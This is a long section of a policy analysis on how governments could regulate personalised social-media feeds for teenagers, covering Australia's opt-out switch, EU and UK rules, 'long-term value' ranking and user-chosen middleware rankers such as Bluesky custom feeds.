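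Constantin is largely right about engagement. If the aim is to reduce compulsive use, a large fall in time spent counts in the policy's favour. Mosseri's 50% figure is also a striking admission of how much of that time depends on ranking, and it fits the results of the 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram. But "engagement" can mean several things. A teenager probably gains something if she watches half as many strangers' videos, though she may lose something if she comments on half as many of her friends' photos. Mosseri's figure is an upper one with no published study behind it, so we can't tell from it which of these happened.

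The fall in satisfaction is a better argument against the policy. Wells can't dismiss it as easily as lost advertising revenue, because people who enjoy an app less are worse off in at least one respect. But if Instagram gave a random group of users a chronological feed, most of them hadn't wanted it, and their average satisfaction would be weak evidence about the satisfaction of people who chose it themselves. With an off switch, anyone who dislikes the result can change back. Mosseri's figure is therefore much stronger evidence against a feed limit, which a 15-year-old can't reverse, than against the Australian plan he was criticising.

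Satisfaction can also be a misleading guide to compulsive use. Someone who has just given up a habit may well be less satisfied for a week or two, and trials of short social media breaks provide weak evidence of this effect. It would help to know whether Instagram's scores recovered after a month. Twitter users barely preferred ranked posts, so a sharp drop on Instagram would suggest that ranking matters more there, which is plausible because the app shows so much video from strangers.

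Mosseri's point about brands is the most useful because it identifies a real flaw in chronological feeds. Suppose a girl follows 100 friends who each post once every five days, and 20 brands that each post four times a day. Her feed gets 20 posts a day from friends and 80 from brands, so brands fill 80% of it even though they are only a sixth of the accounts she follows. If she had switched off ranking to see more of her friends' posts, she would reasonably conclude that the switch didn't work.

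Constantin answers that Instagram created this problem by rewarding professional accounts that posted a lot, and that removing the ranking won't immediately change their habits. That criticism of the company is fair, but it doesn't help the girl. Two simple changes would reduce the problem. If the app showed at most one post a day from each account, she would see 20 posts from friends and 20 from brands. If it also put accounts that follow her back at the top, she would see all her friends' posts first. Neither change requires predicting what she will click, and X already gives less weight to repeated posts.

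Albanese and Wells describe the alternative feed by whose posts it contains and don't require strict time order, so Instagram could make these improvements itself. But it has little commercial reason to, because a company that expects to lose half of a user's engagement when she switches feeds gains if the alternative is dull enough to send her back to the personalised one. An off switch therefore relies on the platform to build a good competitor to its own most profitable product. The minister could require basic protections, such as a limit on repeated posts and full access to messages, without deciding how the rest of the feed should look.

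### The free-speech objections

The personalised feed also has defenders who care little about Instagram's satisfaction scores. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Australia’s proposed algorithmic opt-out gets pushback* that the conservative commentator Michael Shellenberger and Mosseri separately opposed parts of the plan in October. The conservative opposition objected mainly to state power over speech. The Liberal Party's *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form* argues that the September draft has too few safeguards for journalism and would give politicians sweeping powers over lawful speech. Angus Taylor, the opposition leader, called the bill "a blank check for political censorship" and has promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election. David Brat, the American ambassador, warned that vaguely defined harms and very large penalties would push platforms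 to remove lawful posts.

Albanese said that giving people an alternative to algorithmic feeds isn't censorship and called his opponents disingenuous, according to FBC News. Wayne Hawkins also argues, in Independent Australia's *Australia’s algorithm opt-out is a fight for freedom of choice*, that the switch gives people more control over what they see without restricting what anyone can say. This defence is convincing because no post disappears and anyone who wants the personalised feed can keep it. People with few followers will reach fewer strangers if many users switch off recommendations, but they have no strong claim to an audience that has opted out.

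Critics object mainly to other parts of the bill, which the government has defended less convincingly. The draft lets the minister add any material that she is satisfied may cause serious harm, even if it is legal, although Wells said that the law covers only illegal content for adults. Wells defended the power with the example of Grok, the AI model on X, which began letting users "nudify" photographs of people in late December 2025. She said the power would have let her consult eSafety and declare the practice a serious harm while Parliament was on holiday, and that the Senate could have overturned her decision when it returned.

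That is a sensible use of the power, and the Senate's veto is a real check. But a future minister might use the power for something much closer to political argument, and a company facing a penalty of 5% of its revenue might remove doubtful posts long before the Senate voted. Davis worries about this from the opposite political direction. He thinks a duty to protect people from listed kinds of content will encourage platforms to keep focusing on removing posts, when the reform was meant to make them change their systems. The off switch avoids both problems, which suggests Australia could have passed it separately with less opposition.

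### Whether a choice suits minors

There is a good case for giving adults a well-designed switch, even without proof that it improves anyone's mood, because it has almost no downside for people who ignore it. In October, Wells argued that platforms are "optimized for engagement and for attachment, not for well-being", and an adult who agrees with her can turn personalised ranking off. The case is weaker for teenagers, because those who most need a different feed may be the least able to stick with it.

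Some would certainly benefit. Jim Hungerford, of the eating disorder charity Butterfly Foundation, said at the September launch that people contact its helpline every day about feeds full of idealised and weight-focused content. The research on donated viewing histories supports part of this. A girl in that position may badly want to stop the videos without losing her friends, and a lasting switch would let her do so in one step. (It would work less well if she already follows the accounts that post them.)

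But the switch also lets her turn the videos back on at midnight. Being able to choose "over and over" supports her autonomy but makes a habit harder to break. It could help if switching to the followed-accounts feed took effect at once but switching back took a day, because the decision she made in the afternoon would then still hold that night. The choice would still be hers, and the platform wouldn't need to judge whether her use had become compulsive.

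The timing of Australia's prompt may also make it less effective for young people. New users will see it when they sign up, typically at 16 if the account ban has worked. At that point they follow nobody, so the followed-accounts feed is empty while the personalised one is full of entertaining videos, and most people would pick that one. Asking again after three months would make the choice much fairer, because they would have some friends to follow and some idea of how the ranking affects their evenings. By then, though, the recommendations will have influenced whom they follow.

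The effect of switching off recommendations also depends on what other teenagers do. If a 16-year-old switches them off while her classmates keep them, she will miss some of the videos they talk about. That loss would be smaller if the whole class started on the same non-profiled feed. Making that feed the default can achieve this while leaving everyone free to switch away, whereas with a prompt each teenager has to choose the feed without knowing whether her classmates will.

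For 16- and 17-year-olds, the reversible default that Britain proposed in July therefore looks better than Australia's neutral question. It would reach teenagers who have no strong preference, and those who want recommendations could still have them. Its main weakness is that the heaviest users are likely to be among the first to turn personalised ranking back on. A government that wants to change their feeds as well has to remove the choice, as California does for under-16s, or change what the ranking is designed to optimise.

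## Requiring platforms to rank differently

A law can allow personalised feeds but require platforms to rank posts for different goals. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, whose *Better Feeds* is the fullest proposal of this kind, says lawmakers face a "false choice" if they consider only today's feeds and chronological ones. Supporters of the proposal argue that a ranking algorithm can move a harmful post down, whereas a chronological feed orders posts only by time. A platform with a chronological feed can still delete posts, but deletion is a poor solution for an ordinary diet video, which may be harmless to most viewers but bad for a girl recovering from anorexia. To show her fewer such videos without removing them for everyone, the platform has to use information about her.

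Companies make a broader version of this argument. Diab records that Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said people would see "more, not less" hate speech, misinformation and harmful content without algorithmic feeds. The 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram supports his claim for untrustworthy posts, but the Facebook results do not support it for uncivil posts.

The experiments that kept the ranking but changed its goal are better evidence, and they left adults on Twitter and X less angry. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* describes a larger test, in which a browser extension gave desktop users alternative rankings that made them less polarized without reducing their engagement. The researchers expect bigger effects if a platform adopted such rankings, because their extension couldn't change feeds on phones and gave creators little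 reason to post differently. That is plausible but untested, and because these results concern politics, they don't show how much a better ranking would help a teenager's sleep or body image.

Protecting the girl with anorexia automatically would also require the platform to infer from her viewing that she may be ill, and so to hold sensitive health information about a child. If she tells the platform that she doesn't want dieting videos, it needs to store only that request. Most proposals for better ranking therefore give more weight to what users say they want than to what they watch.

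### The Knight-Georgetown proposal

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's expert group wants platforms to rank for "long-term user value", which the institute defines as outcomes that match users' considered, forward-looking preferences or aspirations. Cooper and Arnao explain that engagement is a poor substitute because people sometimes act on impulse and sometimes deliberate. A comment may reflect a flash of anger, and a long session may include scrolling that the user later regrets. A platform can learn more by asking users what they want, surveying them afterwards, or using signs of quality that users have chosen.

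Suppose a platform tests two rankers, each on a random group of teenagers. The next day, it asks the teenagers about each post they opened. These per-person averages are invented.

| | Ranker A | Ranker B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts opened | 20 | 10 |
| "Worth my time" | 8 | 6 |
| "I regret it" | 6 | 1 |
| Neither | 6 | 3 |
| Worthwhile minus regretted | 2 | 5 |

A team that counts clicks will choose A, which gets twice as many as B. A team that counts only worthwhile posts will also choose A, by eight to six, even though it is measuring satisfaction. A team that subtracts regretted posts from worthwhile ones will choose B, which has one regretted post to A's six. This last result depends on how much weight someone decides to give regret. If each regretted post cancels *w* worthwhile ones, A scores 8 − 6*w* and B scores 6 − *w*, so B wins only when *w* is above 0.4.

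The institute would require platforms to publish the data and weights that go into their rankings, how they measure long-term value, and the metrics by which they judge the teams that build the rankings. Those metrics matter because a team rewarded for raising time spent this quarter has a reason to do so whatever the ranker's official goal. Platforms would also have to let users choose which kinds of posts they want recommended or blocked, and honour those choices.

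To measure long-term effects, platforms would run "holdout" experiments, in which the app stays the same for a random group of users for at least 12 months while everyone else receives the year's changes. Comparing the two groups would show whether the changes raised clicks in the first month but left people less satisfied by the end of the year. Platforms would publish the combined results, and an independent body would audit them.

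A holdout of this kind tests only the changes made during the year. If the ranker was already bad for teenagers in January, both groups would start with it, and the comparison could still look reassuring. Measuring the effect of the ranking itself would require another group with a non-personalised feed. Nobody appears to have published that experiment on teenagers, but regulators could ask for such a group at little extra cost.

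By default, minors would get the ranker designed for long-term value, or a non-personalised feed if the platform knows too little to build that ranker. The fallback is sensible, but a company that wants to keep personalising will naturally say it knows enough, so someone else needs to judge its evidence.

### Ofcom's children's codes

Britain already requires some platforms to rank posts differently for children. The Online Safety Act obliges services that children are likely to use to protect them from harmful material, and Ofcom's Protection of Children Codes, in force since July 2025, describe how. Services that recommend posts and pose enough risk should keep pornography and anything likely to promote suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's recommended feeds. They should make other harmful material, such as bullying, violent content and dangerous stunts, much less prominent.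 Large services should also let children give negative feedback on recommended posts, and use it to adjust what they recommend.

The Act's duties are binding, but the codes are only one way to meet them. The law treats a company that follows the codes' relevant measures as complying, while a company that uses its own measures must be able to explain how they meet the duty.

These measures restrict particular kinds of content but don't change the ranking's overall goal. Once a platform has removed or demoted the listed material, it can still rank everything else for engagement. A video promoting anorexia should disappear from Maya's feed, but an ordinary diet video could stay at the top because she is likely to share it.

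### What the EU asks of platforms

European rules come closer to regulating the goal. Besides the non-profiled option in Article 38, the Digital Services Act has a general duty to children in Article 28. Platforms that minors can use, except those run by small companies, must take "appropriate and proportionate measures" to give minors a high level of privacy, safety and security. In July 2025, the European Commission published more than 60 pages of guidelines to make this duty more concrete (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*).

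The guidelines distinguish explicit signals, such as a survey answer or a topic that a child selects, from implicit ones that a platform infers from behaviour. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, platforms should rely more on explicit signals and should not use implicit signals of engagement unless this is in the child's best interests. The institute had urged the Commission to go further and require ranking for long-term value. It also wanted guidance on how platforms could make predictions from explicit preferences, since a platform must still choose among thousands of videos for a child who asks for astronomy.

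Dreyer points out in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* ("The planned EU KIDS Act") that Article 28 is binding but the guidelines aren't. They still matter in practice because the Commission also wrote them to help national regulators interpret the article. A platform can protect children in another way, but it may have to justify its approach to a regulator who is using the guidelines.

The Digital Services Act also requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks to minors. The Commission has used these duties to challenge the design of TikTok, Instagram and Facebook. On 6 February 2026, it issued preliminary findings against TikTok over infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and its recommender system. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the Commission's argument that a constant supply of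 new videos can put people into "autopilot mode". TikTok called this account of its platform "categorically false".

On 10 July, the European Commission objected to the same four kinds of feature at Meta in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026). According to Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), the Commission wants Meta to switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add real screen-time breaks and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". In a statement reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2026), Meta says the findings don't properly reflect what it has done to protect teenagers.

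A company required to make its ranking "less engagement-oriented" couldn't tell how far it had to go. Cutting the weight on shares from 20 to 19 would literally satisfy the requirement.

The Commission was more precise on 6 November, in its preliminary findings on TikTok's main feed, "For You". It wants TikTok to give more weight to users' explicit preferences, stop using viewing time to recommend videos, and make its controls easier to reach (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). It considers the existing "not interested" button ineffective at reducing harmful recommendations. Officials described the findings as EU regulators' first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommender (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*).

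The January audit of TikTok supports the demand to stop ranking by viewing time, because accounts got far more mental health videos just by lingering on them. A ranker that ignored viewing time couldn't react this way. It also couldn't detect that a user skips such videos, so TikTok would need controls that people actually use. Viewers actively engage with few of the videos they see, so the ranker would have much less data and its recommendations would probably become less accurate. TikTok says the audit's findings "distort" how its platform works.

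All three findings are preliminary. The companies can examine the Commission's evidence and reply before it decides whether they broke the law, and it can fine them only after a final decision. The Commission is still investigating possible "rabbit holes" on Facebook and Instagram, so it may make more demands about Meta's ranking.

Verfassungsblog calls the legal basis of the Meta finding "contestable". The Commission has a reasonable argument, because the Digital Services Act lists changes to recommenders among the ways to reduce risk. But *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that "addictive design" first appeared in the operative provisions of EU legislation in two proposals from autumn 2026. A court reviewing a fine under the Digital Services Act would have to decide whether the Act's general duties already cover addictive design.

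### The two European proposals

One of those proposals is the KIDS Act, which the Commission adopted on 17 September. It would turn parts of the Article 28 guidelines into binding rules. Rijo (2026), in *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts*, describes what its Article 10 would require for users under 18:

- The recommender gives "primary weight" to preferences that the minor has stated.
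- Recommendations based on implicit signals of engagement are off by default.
- The platform uses no personal data from outside the service.
- The company evaluates the recommender by quality, safety and mental-health outcomes.

The European approach differs from the American feed limits. California's law probably forbids recommendations based on a child's saved interest in astronomy, whereas under the KIDS Act that kind of information should count most. The European approach would let children discover new things on request, while stopping platforms from building the feed around whatever they happen to linger on.

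The KIDS Act would also ban children under 15 from opening their own accounts on services that meet any of several tests for risk, though parents could set up restricted accounts for 13- and 14-year-olds. The ranking rules would therefore mainly benefit people aged 15 to 17. Adults would get the same protections until the platform established that they were over 18, so those who wanted the usual feed might need an age check.

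Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must both agree before the KIDS Act becomes law. Parliament may want a stricter rule. One of its committees has called for the EU to ban engagement-based recommenders for minors and end recommendations based on profiling them, according to SCL's *European Parliament committee calls for new EU measures*. Ending profiling-based recommendations would bring Europe close to a feed limit.

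The other proposal is the Digital Fairness Act, a draft general consumer law that the Commission published on 11 November 2026. Parliament and the Council had not taken positions when EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) appeared the next day. The law would apply 12 months after entering into force and allow fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

Its Article 17 covers features that encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and rewards for daily streaks. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) explains in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that companies would mostly have to let users switch these off. The Commission considered making "off" the default for everyone but decided against it, partly because this would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights,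 expects confusing settings like those on cookie banners. Of the respondents to the Commission's consultation who supported action on addictive design, 58% wanted such features to be opt-in.

The Digital Fairness Act would therefore do less than the KIDS Act to change what rankings optimise for. If both became law as drafted, a 17-year-old would have implicit recommendations turned off by default, while an adult who struggled to stop using the app would have to find the setting to turn them off.

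### How much say a regulator gets

A government that can tell a platform how to rank posts gains influence over what people see. The extent of that influence depends on what the rule specifies. Ofcom's codes name types of content, so they give the state the most direct influence. The Commission's demand about viewing time applies equally to videos about dieting, religion and football, which makes it hard to use against a particular opinion. The institute's disclosures and holdouts leave most of the ranking to the company.

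Rules about content can also cause harm without any political intent. Automatic labels are often wrong, and a platform that fears a fine for missing a video about self-harm may demote everything on the subject, including videos by people who describe their recovery. A child who wants that support then loses it, whereas an engagement-based ranker would at least have detected her interest.

American courts are likely to be sceptical of rules about a ranking's goal. Diab thinks that under *Moody*, a law directly targeting an algorithm's make-up would probably violate the First Amendment. Cooper and Arnao admit they can't guarantee their own proposals would survive a legal challenge. The institute suggests some of its stronger measures, such as ranking adults' feeds for long-term value by default and publishing measurements of harm to at-risk groups, only for places where the law allows more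 regulation.

A feed limit may be easier to defend in the United States than the more careful remedy of requiring platforms to rank differently. Judge Davila refused to block California's limit because he thought the companies' feeds reflected their users. A law requiring Meta to promote what is good for teenagers would make the company decide what that is, which looks much more like editorial judgement. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by requiring platforms to follow each child's stated preferences.

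### Measuring long-term value

Later satisfaction is harder to measure than clicks. Jonathan Stray, a researcher on recommender systems, also warns against assuming that engagement is worthless. In Tech Policy Press' *Ranking content on signals other than user engagement*, he says that ranking by engagement helps keep users over the long term, and that someone who returns for months or years is probably getting something out of the product.

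Continued use may be a fair sign of long-term value for most users, but people also return to habits they would like to break. A platform that measured long-term value only by whether users were still there a year later would count a compulsive habit as a success. It also needs to ask users whether they want to use it less, and perhaps to measure their sleep.

Large platforms can survey far more users than outside researchers can. With about 40,000 answers from each group in an experiment, a platform would have an 80% chance of detecting a wellbeing difference of 0.02 standard deviations, far smaller than most experiments can find. If only 2% of users answered, each group would need two million people, which is possible for Instagram but not for a small rival. The results could still be biased, because the people who answer may be unusually happy or annoyed, and those who hate the app may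 have left before the survey.

Like other experiments on individuals, a holdout also doesn't fully capture effects that spread between users, because those in the frozen group still see posts made for the new ranking and talk to friends who use it. These faults are good reasons to treat the results cautiously, but the companies already make decisions using experiments that share most of them and are usually shorter.

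### Companies marking their own work

A harder objection to answer is that the company would choose the measure, run the test and report the result. Meta stopped its research on Facebook deactivation after unwelcome findings. The Commission says TikTok identified some of the problems with its feed in its own risk assessments but failed to analyse them properly. Existing disclosure duties haven't solved this. Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish the "main parameters" of their recommenders, but Cooper and Arnao found that no company describes all its data sources or how it judges a recommender's success.

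Independent audits would help, provided the auditor can see the raw results and the company must register its measures before the experiment starts. Otherwise, the company could test ten measures of satisfaction and publish the one that favours its ranker, as the choice of *w* did for A and B. The KIDS Act would require audited compliance plans from large platforms, and the Commission says it would be up to platforms "to show they are safe by design".

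Outsiders can check some rules without the company's help. To check a ban on ranking by viewing time, a regulator could open many pairs of test accounts, give both accounts in each pair the same stated interests, and have only one linger on dieting videos. If the feeds consistently differed, the platform would still be using viewing time. No such test can show whether a ranking system serves a teenager's long-term interests, so a rule about signals is easier to enforce than a duty to serve those interests. The rule is also narrower, because a company that obeyed it could still use the permitted signals to keep teenagers watching.

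## Ranking providers chosen by the user

Even a platform that obeys every rule about ranking earns more when people watch more. Another remedy is to let the user choose a ranking provider, or middleware, to order the feed instead of the platform. The provider can be a company, a charity or an individual.

The ranker that favoured Maya's friends and left out dieting posts was one such provider. A girl recovering from anorexia could similarly choose a ranker run by an eating disorder charity, without the platform having to infer that she was ill. (Her choice of ranker would itself be sensitive information, though.)

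### Three versions of the idea

Stephen Wolfram, who runs a software company, put the idea to a US Senate subcommittee in June 2019. Wolfram (2019) recounts in *Testifying at the Senate about A.I.-Selected Content on the Internet* that the subcommittee wanted to know whether platforms should have to explain their algorithms. He thought useful explanations were impossible because people can't follow how a well-optimised model works. He also opposed removing personal data from the ranking, since a system that has no data about the user can only suggest whatever is most popular. He proposed letting users choose whom to trust and described two kinds of outsider they could pick.

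A "final ranking provider" would take over the last stage of ranking. Its program would put posts in order using the platform's features, which are numerical descriptions of posts and users. The platform would display the result, sell advertising beside it and pay the provider a commission. A "constraint provider" would leave the ranking to the platform but set a condition for it, such as showing equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning items on average. The platform would then train its own model to meet the condition. Wolfram expected the second approach to be harder, because each set of constraints would in effect need its own version of the system. But it might suit an eating disorder charity, which has views on dieting videos but not on how to order the rest of the feed.

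In *Protocols, Not Platforms*, Techdirt founder Mike Masnick called for a bigger change, with social media returning to open protocols, which are shared technical rules that any company can build on. On such a network, a ranking provider doesn't need permission from a single owner. Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, cited the essay in December 2019 when he announced a team called Bluesky to explore rebuilding Twitter as a protocol (Masnick, 2019).

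A Stanford working group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama made the idea better known in 2020. The group worried mainly about the platforms' power over political debate, and Fukuyama told ProMarket (2020) that he preferred middleware to antitrust remedies. At first the group left open how much a provider would control, which at the extreme could include Facebook's whole interface. In *The Future of Platform Power*, published in July 2021, Fukuyama concluded that only a lighter version was politically feasible, such as a service that adds credibility ratings to news sources. Under this version, the platforms would keep removing pornography, graphic violence and incitement.

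These differences matter for a teenager who can't stop scrolling, because a final ranking provider could change which video comes next, whereas credibility ratings would not. All three proposals were responses to arguments about speech, politics and corporate power, so none was developed with children in mind.

### What happens when the feed loads

Bluesky later became a separate company and a social network of its own, with more than 45 million users. Since 2023 it has let anyone create a "custom feed", which other users can add to their app. Suppose Maya opens one:

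1. The provider has already been collecting data. Bluesky's public stream carries posts, likes and reposts as they happen, and the provider saves whatever it needs.
2. When Maya opens the feed, Bluesky sends the provider a request with a signed token that identifies her account.
3. The provider selects and orders some posts, then sends back a list of their identifiers. The list doesn't include any text, pictures or video.
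4. Bluesky looks up the posts, leaves out any that its moderators have removed or that come from accounts she has blocked, and sends the rest to her app.
5. If Maya asks for more or less of something, Bluesky can pass her request to the provider. Her likes reach the provider through the public stream.

The provider can therefore build a record of its users. In *Serving the For You feed*, the pseudonymous developer Spacecowboy describes how this works for a popular custom feed they run. The program logs which posts it has returned and records when a user likes one or asks to see fewer like it. Spacecowboy uses the log to test changes to the ranking, much as Meta does with its own experiments.

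Wolfram's version wouldn't need a public stream, because the platform would supply the features. The platform would also have to give providers examples of posts and users with their features, since providers couldn't interpret the numbers without examples. A third method is to reorder posts on their way from the platform to the user's screen, as the browser extensions did in the experiments on X.

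| Method | What the provider's software receives | What it sends back | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider keeps its own copy of posts (Bluesky) | Public posts and likes, and the identity of each user who opens the feed | A list of post identifiers | It can't rank posts it isn't allowed to see |
| Provider's program uses the platform's features (Wolfram) | Numbers describing the posts and the user | A ranking | The platform decides what the numbers capture |
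| Provider reorders a finished batch | The posts the platform has already chosen for this user | The batch, reordered or trimmed | Good posts may never have been in the batch |

The limitation in the second row arises because a platform's software picks features that help it predict clicks and shares. If those features are the same for a video about dieting and one about cooking, the charity's ranker can't tell them apart. Wolfram also warned that software can deduce almost any fact about a person from enough related data, so sending numbers instead of the original data does little to protect privacy. He therefore suggested running the provider's program on the platform's own servers.

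### What Bluesky's users have built

Bluesky shows that many people will make feeds if a platform lets them. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (Zhou, Wang and Zhang, 2026) analysed 88,302 custom feeds by 41,955 creators and interviewed 24 people who make them. Bluesky doesn't reveal who has viewed a feed, so the researchers counted likes as a proxy for use. About 44% of the feeds had no likes. The rest had a median of three, and only 121 had more than 1,000.

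Most custom feeds are also much simpler than the ranker Maya chose. A typical one collects every post containing certain words, hashtags or emoji, so it works more like a channel about gardening or board games than a replacement for the platform's ranking. Only one of the 24 creators described running a personalised algorithm. Some didn't fully understand the filters they had written and avoided changing them.

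Bluesky's most popular custom feed, Spacecowboy's "For You", finds people who liked the same posts as the user and shows what else they have liked recently. About 72,000 people open it each day. Roughly a million people like something on Bluesky daily, which Spacecowboy considers the best available measure of how many are active. On that basis, the feed reaches about 7% of active users, which is a lot for a hobby project that people have to find for themselves. The share would be lower if many people read Bluesky without liking anything.

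Zhou and colleagues take the success of For You as a sign that an open system can reproduce the personalised feeds it was supposed to replace. They are right, but For You learns mainly from likes and explicit requests, and its basic method doesn't need to know how long anyone lingered on a post. It is therefore closer to what the European Commission wants from TikTok than to TikTok's current feed. Its popularity suggests that many people who choose their own ranker still want recommendations and may not be content with a chronological feed.

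New tools may let people describe the feed they want in ordinary language. In September 2026, Bluesky was testing an AI-assisted feed builder outside its main app, according to Zhou and colleagues, who also cite Bonsai, a research system that takes plain-language instructions. Such a tool could turn "astronomy and my friends, but nothing about dieting" into a filter, then show Maya examples of what it would include and exclude so she could correct it. She would not need technical skill, but she would still have to know what she wanted and update the request as her interests changed. People who open an app to be entertained may not bother.

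### Friends' posts and other people's privacy

A user can let a provider read her own data, but she can't consent for her friends. Daphne Keller (2021), a Stanford specialist in platform law who supports middleware, raised this problem in a reply to Fukuyama, also called *The Future of Platform Power*. She imagines a cousin who shares breastfeeding photos with a short list of friends on Facebook, and asks whether the owner of an outside ranker should get to see the photos if one of those friends hires it. In the 2010s, Facebook let an app collect data about the friends of the app's users, which led to the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

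Fukuyama's group said that ranking providers shouldn't see privately shared posts. Keller thinks this protects the people who shared them but leaves providers with too little to rank. On Facebook, a provider might miss the posts of more than 80% of users, an estimate she bases on a study in which the average user had 328 friends, only about 54 of whom posted publicly. The problem is smaller on Twitter, where about 13% of posts were private.

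Keller wrote about adults, and the problem is probably worse for teenagers. California requires minors' accounts to be private by default. If Maya's friend and cousin both kept that setting, her provider couldn't see the school-trip photo or the revision tips. It could rank only what a football club and two strangers had posted, so a ranker meant to bring her closer to her friends would show her nothing from them.

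Asking every friend for permission would fix this in principle, but Keller expects people would get a constant stream of requests from companies they had never heard of. She also dislikes letting Facebook police its competitors. Wolfram's suggestion to run the ranker on the platform's servers is more promising. Hogg, DiResta and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware*, point out that the provider could hand over its program without ever seeing user data. The program could then rank the cousin's photos for people who are already allowed to see them.

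This would be expensive for platforms, which would have to host other companies' software and give it computing power. Hogg and colleagues doubt that platforms would do so without a profitable deal or a legal requirement. A platform could also make a rival's ranker slow or unreliable, so someone would have to check that it treated outside programs fairly. Richard Reisman proposes a compromise in Tech Policy Press' *How Third Party Social Media Middleware Can Protect Contextual Privacy*. A few closely supervised companies would handle the sensitive data, and many more rankers would work through them. That limits how many companies hold the data, but a teenager's friends would still have to trust a company they hadn't chosen.

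### Speed, moderation and money

Keller also asked whether outsiders could process a platform's data fast enough. People post perhaps 500 million items a day on X, and a ranker has to choose among them in a fraction of a second. Hogg and colleagues think a small company couldn't do this alone. They suggest that a few large services could do the heavy processing and many small rankers could build on their results, as happens on Bluesky.

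For You suggests that ranking Bluesky posts for many users can be inexpensive. Spacecowboy runs it on a gaming PC in a living room for about $30 a month: $20 for electricity, $7 for a small rented server and $3 for web addresses. That is about 0.04 cents a month for each of its 72,000 daily users. The figure excludes the PC and Spacecowboy's time, but renting a similar machine would cost $245 a month. Spacecowboy estimates that the same PC could serve every active Bluesky user if the program switched to calculations that need less computing power.

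The cost would be much higher on Instagram, which is far larger than Bluesky. For You is also cheap because it doesn't have to examine the posts. It stores who liked what over the past 90 days, and a like takes up the same space whether the post is a sentence or a ten-minute video. A ranker that removes dieting videos has to identify them first, which takes much more work.

Keller sees this work as a serious obstacle. Facebook employs tens of thousands of moderators, and no small provider could do the same. She cites the Internet Content Rating Association, which hoped in the early 2000s that churches, charities and other trusted groups would publish lists of websites to block or allow. The groups never appeared, because the work was hard and nobody paid for it. One possible remedy is a shared database, so that a hundred rankers don't each pay to translate the same song. But if they all relied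 on the same judgements, users would have less real choice than they appeared to have.

Fukuyama would avoid much of the cost by leaving most moderation to the platform. In 2021 he didn't know whether AI would let small providers filter the rest. That now looks more feasible, although the language model in the January audit of TikTok was only moderately accurate at spotting harmful videos. An eating disorder charity could combine automatic labels with its own staff's judgement and share the results with other rankers. Bluesky already lets independent groups label posts, with mixed results. Hogg and colleagues report that some groups struggled with the number of requests and others disbanded because of disagreements.

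Most of the people who keep Bluesky's feeds running are volunteers. One large news feed earned its creator $2,000 to $3,000 from advertising in a year, and about half of that went to other projects on the network. The maker of SkyFeed, a free tool that hosted 85% of custom feeds in 2024, said in March 2026 that the service was struggling. An eating disorder charity might pay for a ranker from its own budget, but a market of reliable providers would need a steadier source of income.

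How a provider earns that income will affect how it ranks. Wolfram wanted platforms to pay a commission, and Fukuyama's group wanted the law to make them share advertising revenue. If the payment rises with the number of adverts shown, the provider earns more when Maya keeps scrolling, just as Instagram does. The provider that held people's attention longest could then afford the most promotion, which weakens Wolfram's belief that competition would make providers serve users better. A fixed fee for each user or a subscription would remove most of this incentive, although a subscription might leave poorer families with the platform's own feed.

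### Whether people would choose, and what they would pick

Hogg and colleagues accept that most people rarely change default settings, so a ranker has to offer a clear benefit before anyone will switch. On Bluesky, some creators complain that new users don't know custom feeds exist and that the app's list of suggestions has barely changed in two years. Australia's planned prompt could help if it offered a few outside rankers as well as the platform's two feeds.

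Choice can also end up favouring a few large providers. *Social Media Through Middleware* (Singh, 2025) analyses the risk that the middleware market will consolidate, and argues for separating platforms from the services that rank their posts. Without a rule like this, Meta could offer the best-known "independent" ranker on Instagram itself. A few large providers would still be better than one, as long as people could switch between them easily, but they would recreate some of the power that Fukuyama wanted to disperse.

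Hogg and colleagues say the most common criticism is that people will choose rankers that confirm what they already believe, and give the example of a feed for followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory. Wolfram replied that people would at least know they were choosing a narrow feed, as they do when they pick a television channel. He also suggested that someone could see their usual posts 80% of the time and posts from a very different ranker the other 20%.

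These answers are reasonable for an adult choosing political news, but much less reassuring for a 14-year-old with an eating disorder who picks a ranker devoted to extreme dieting. She may know exactly what she is choosing, and a feed that showed her something else a fifth of the time would still harm her. Platforms would need to keep removing content that promotes eating disorders, whichever ranker a child used.

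### Keeping a child from choosing a more compulsive ranker

Hardly anyone has written about ranking providers for minors. Keller suggests that somebody might "browse a G-rated version of Facebook from Disney", but doesn't discuss whether the parent or the child would make that choice. A child could also choose a version that isn't G-rated.

Suppose Maya chooses a new ranker that is popular at her school because it is more entertaining than the platform's own. It doubles the platform's weight on shares, from 20 to 40, and leaves out predictions that she will tap "not interested". The diet video's score rises from 1.70 to 3.90 and the prank video's from 1.05 to 2.75, while her friend's photo only goes from 1.30 to 1.60. The photo, which the platform had ranked second, is now third behind two strangers' videos.

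Hogg and colleagues warn that ranking providers could compete by offering the "most addictive features", and suggest testing providers against agreed measures. A certification body could warn users about providers that did badly and exclude the worst. They admit it is unclear who should decide what to measure. A test of whether a ranker is good for children would be as hard to design as a measure of long-term value.

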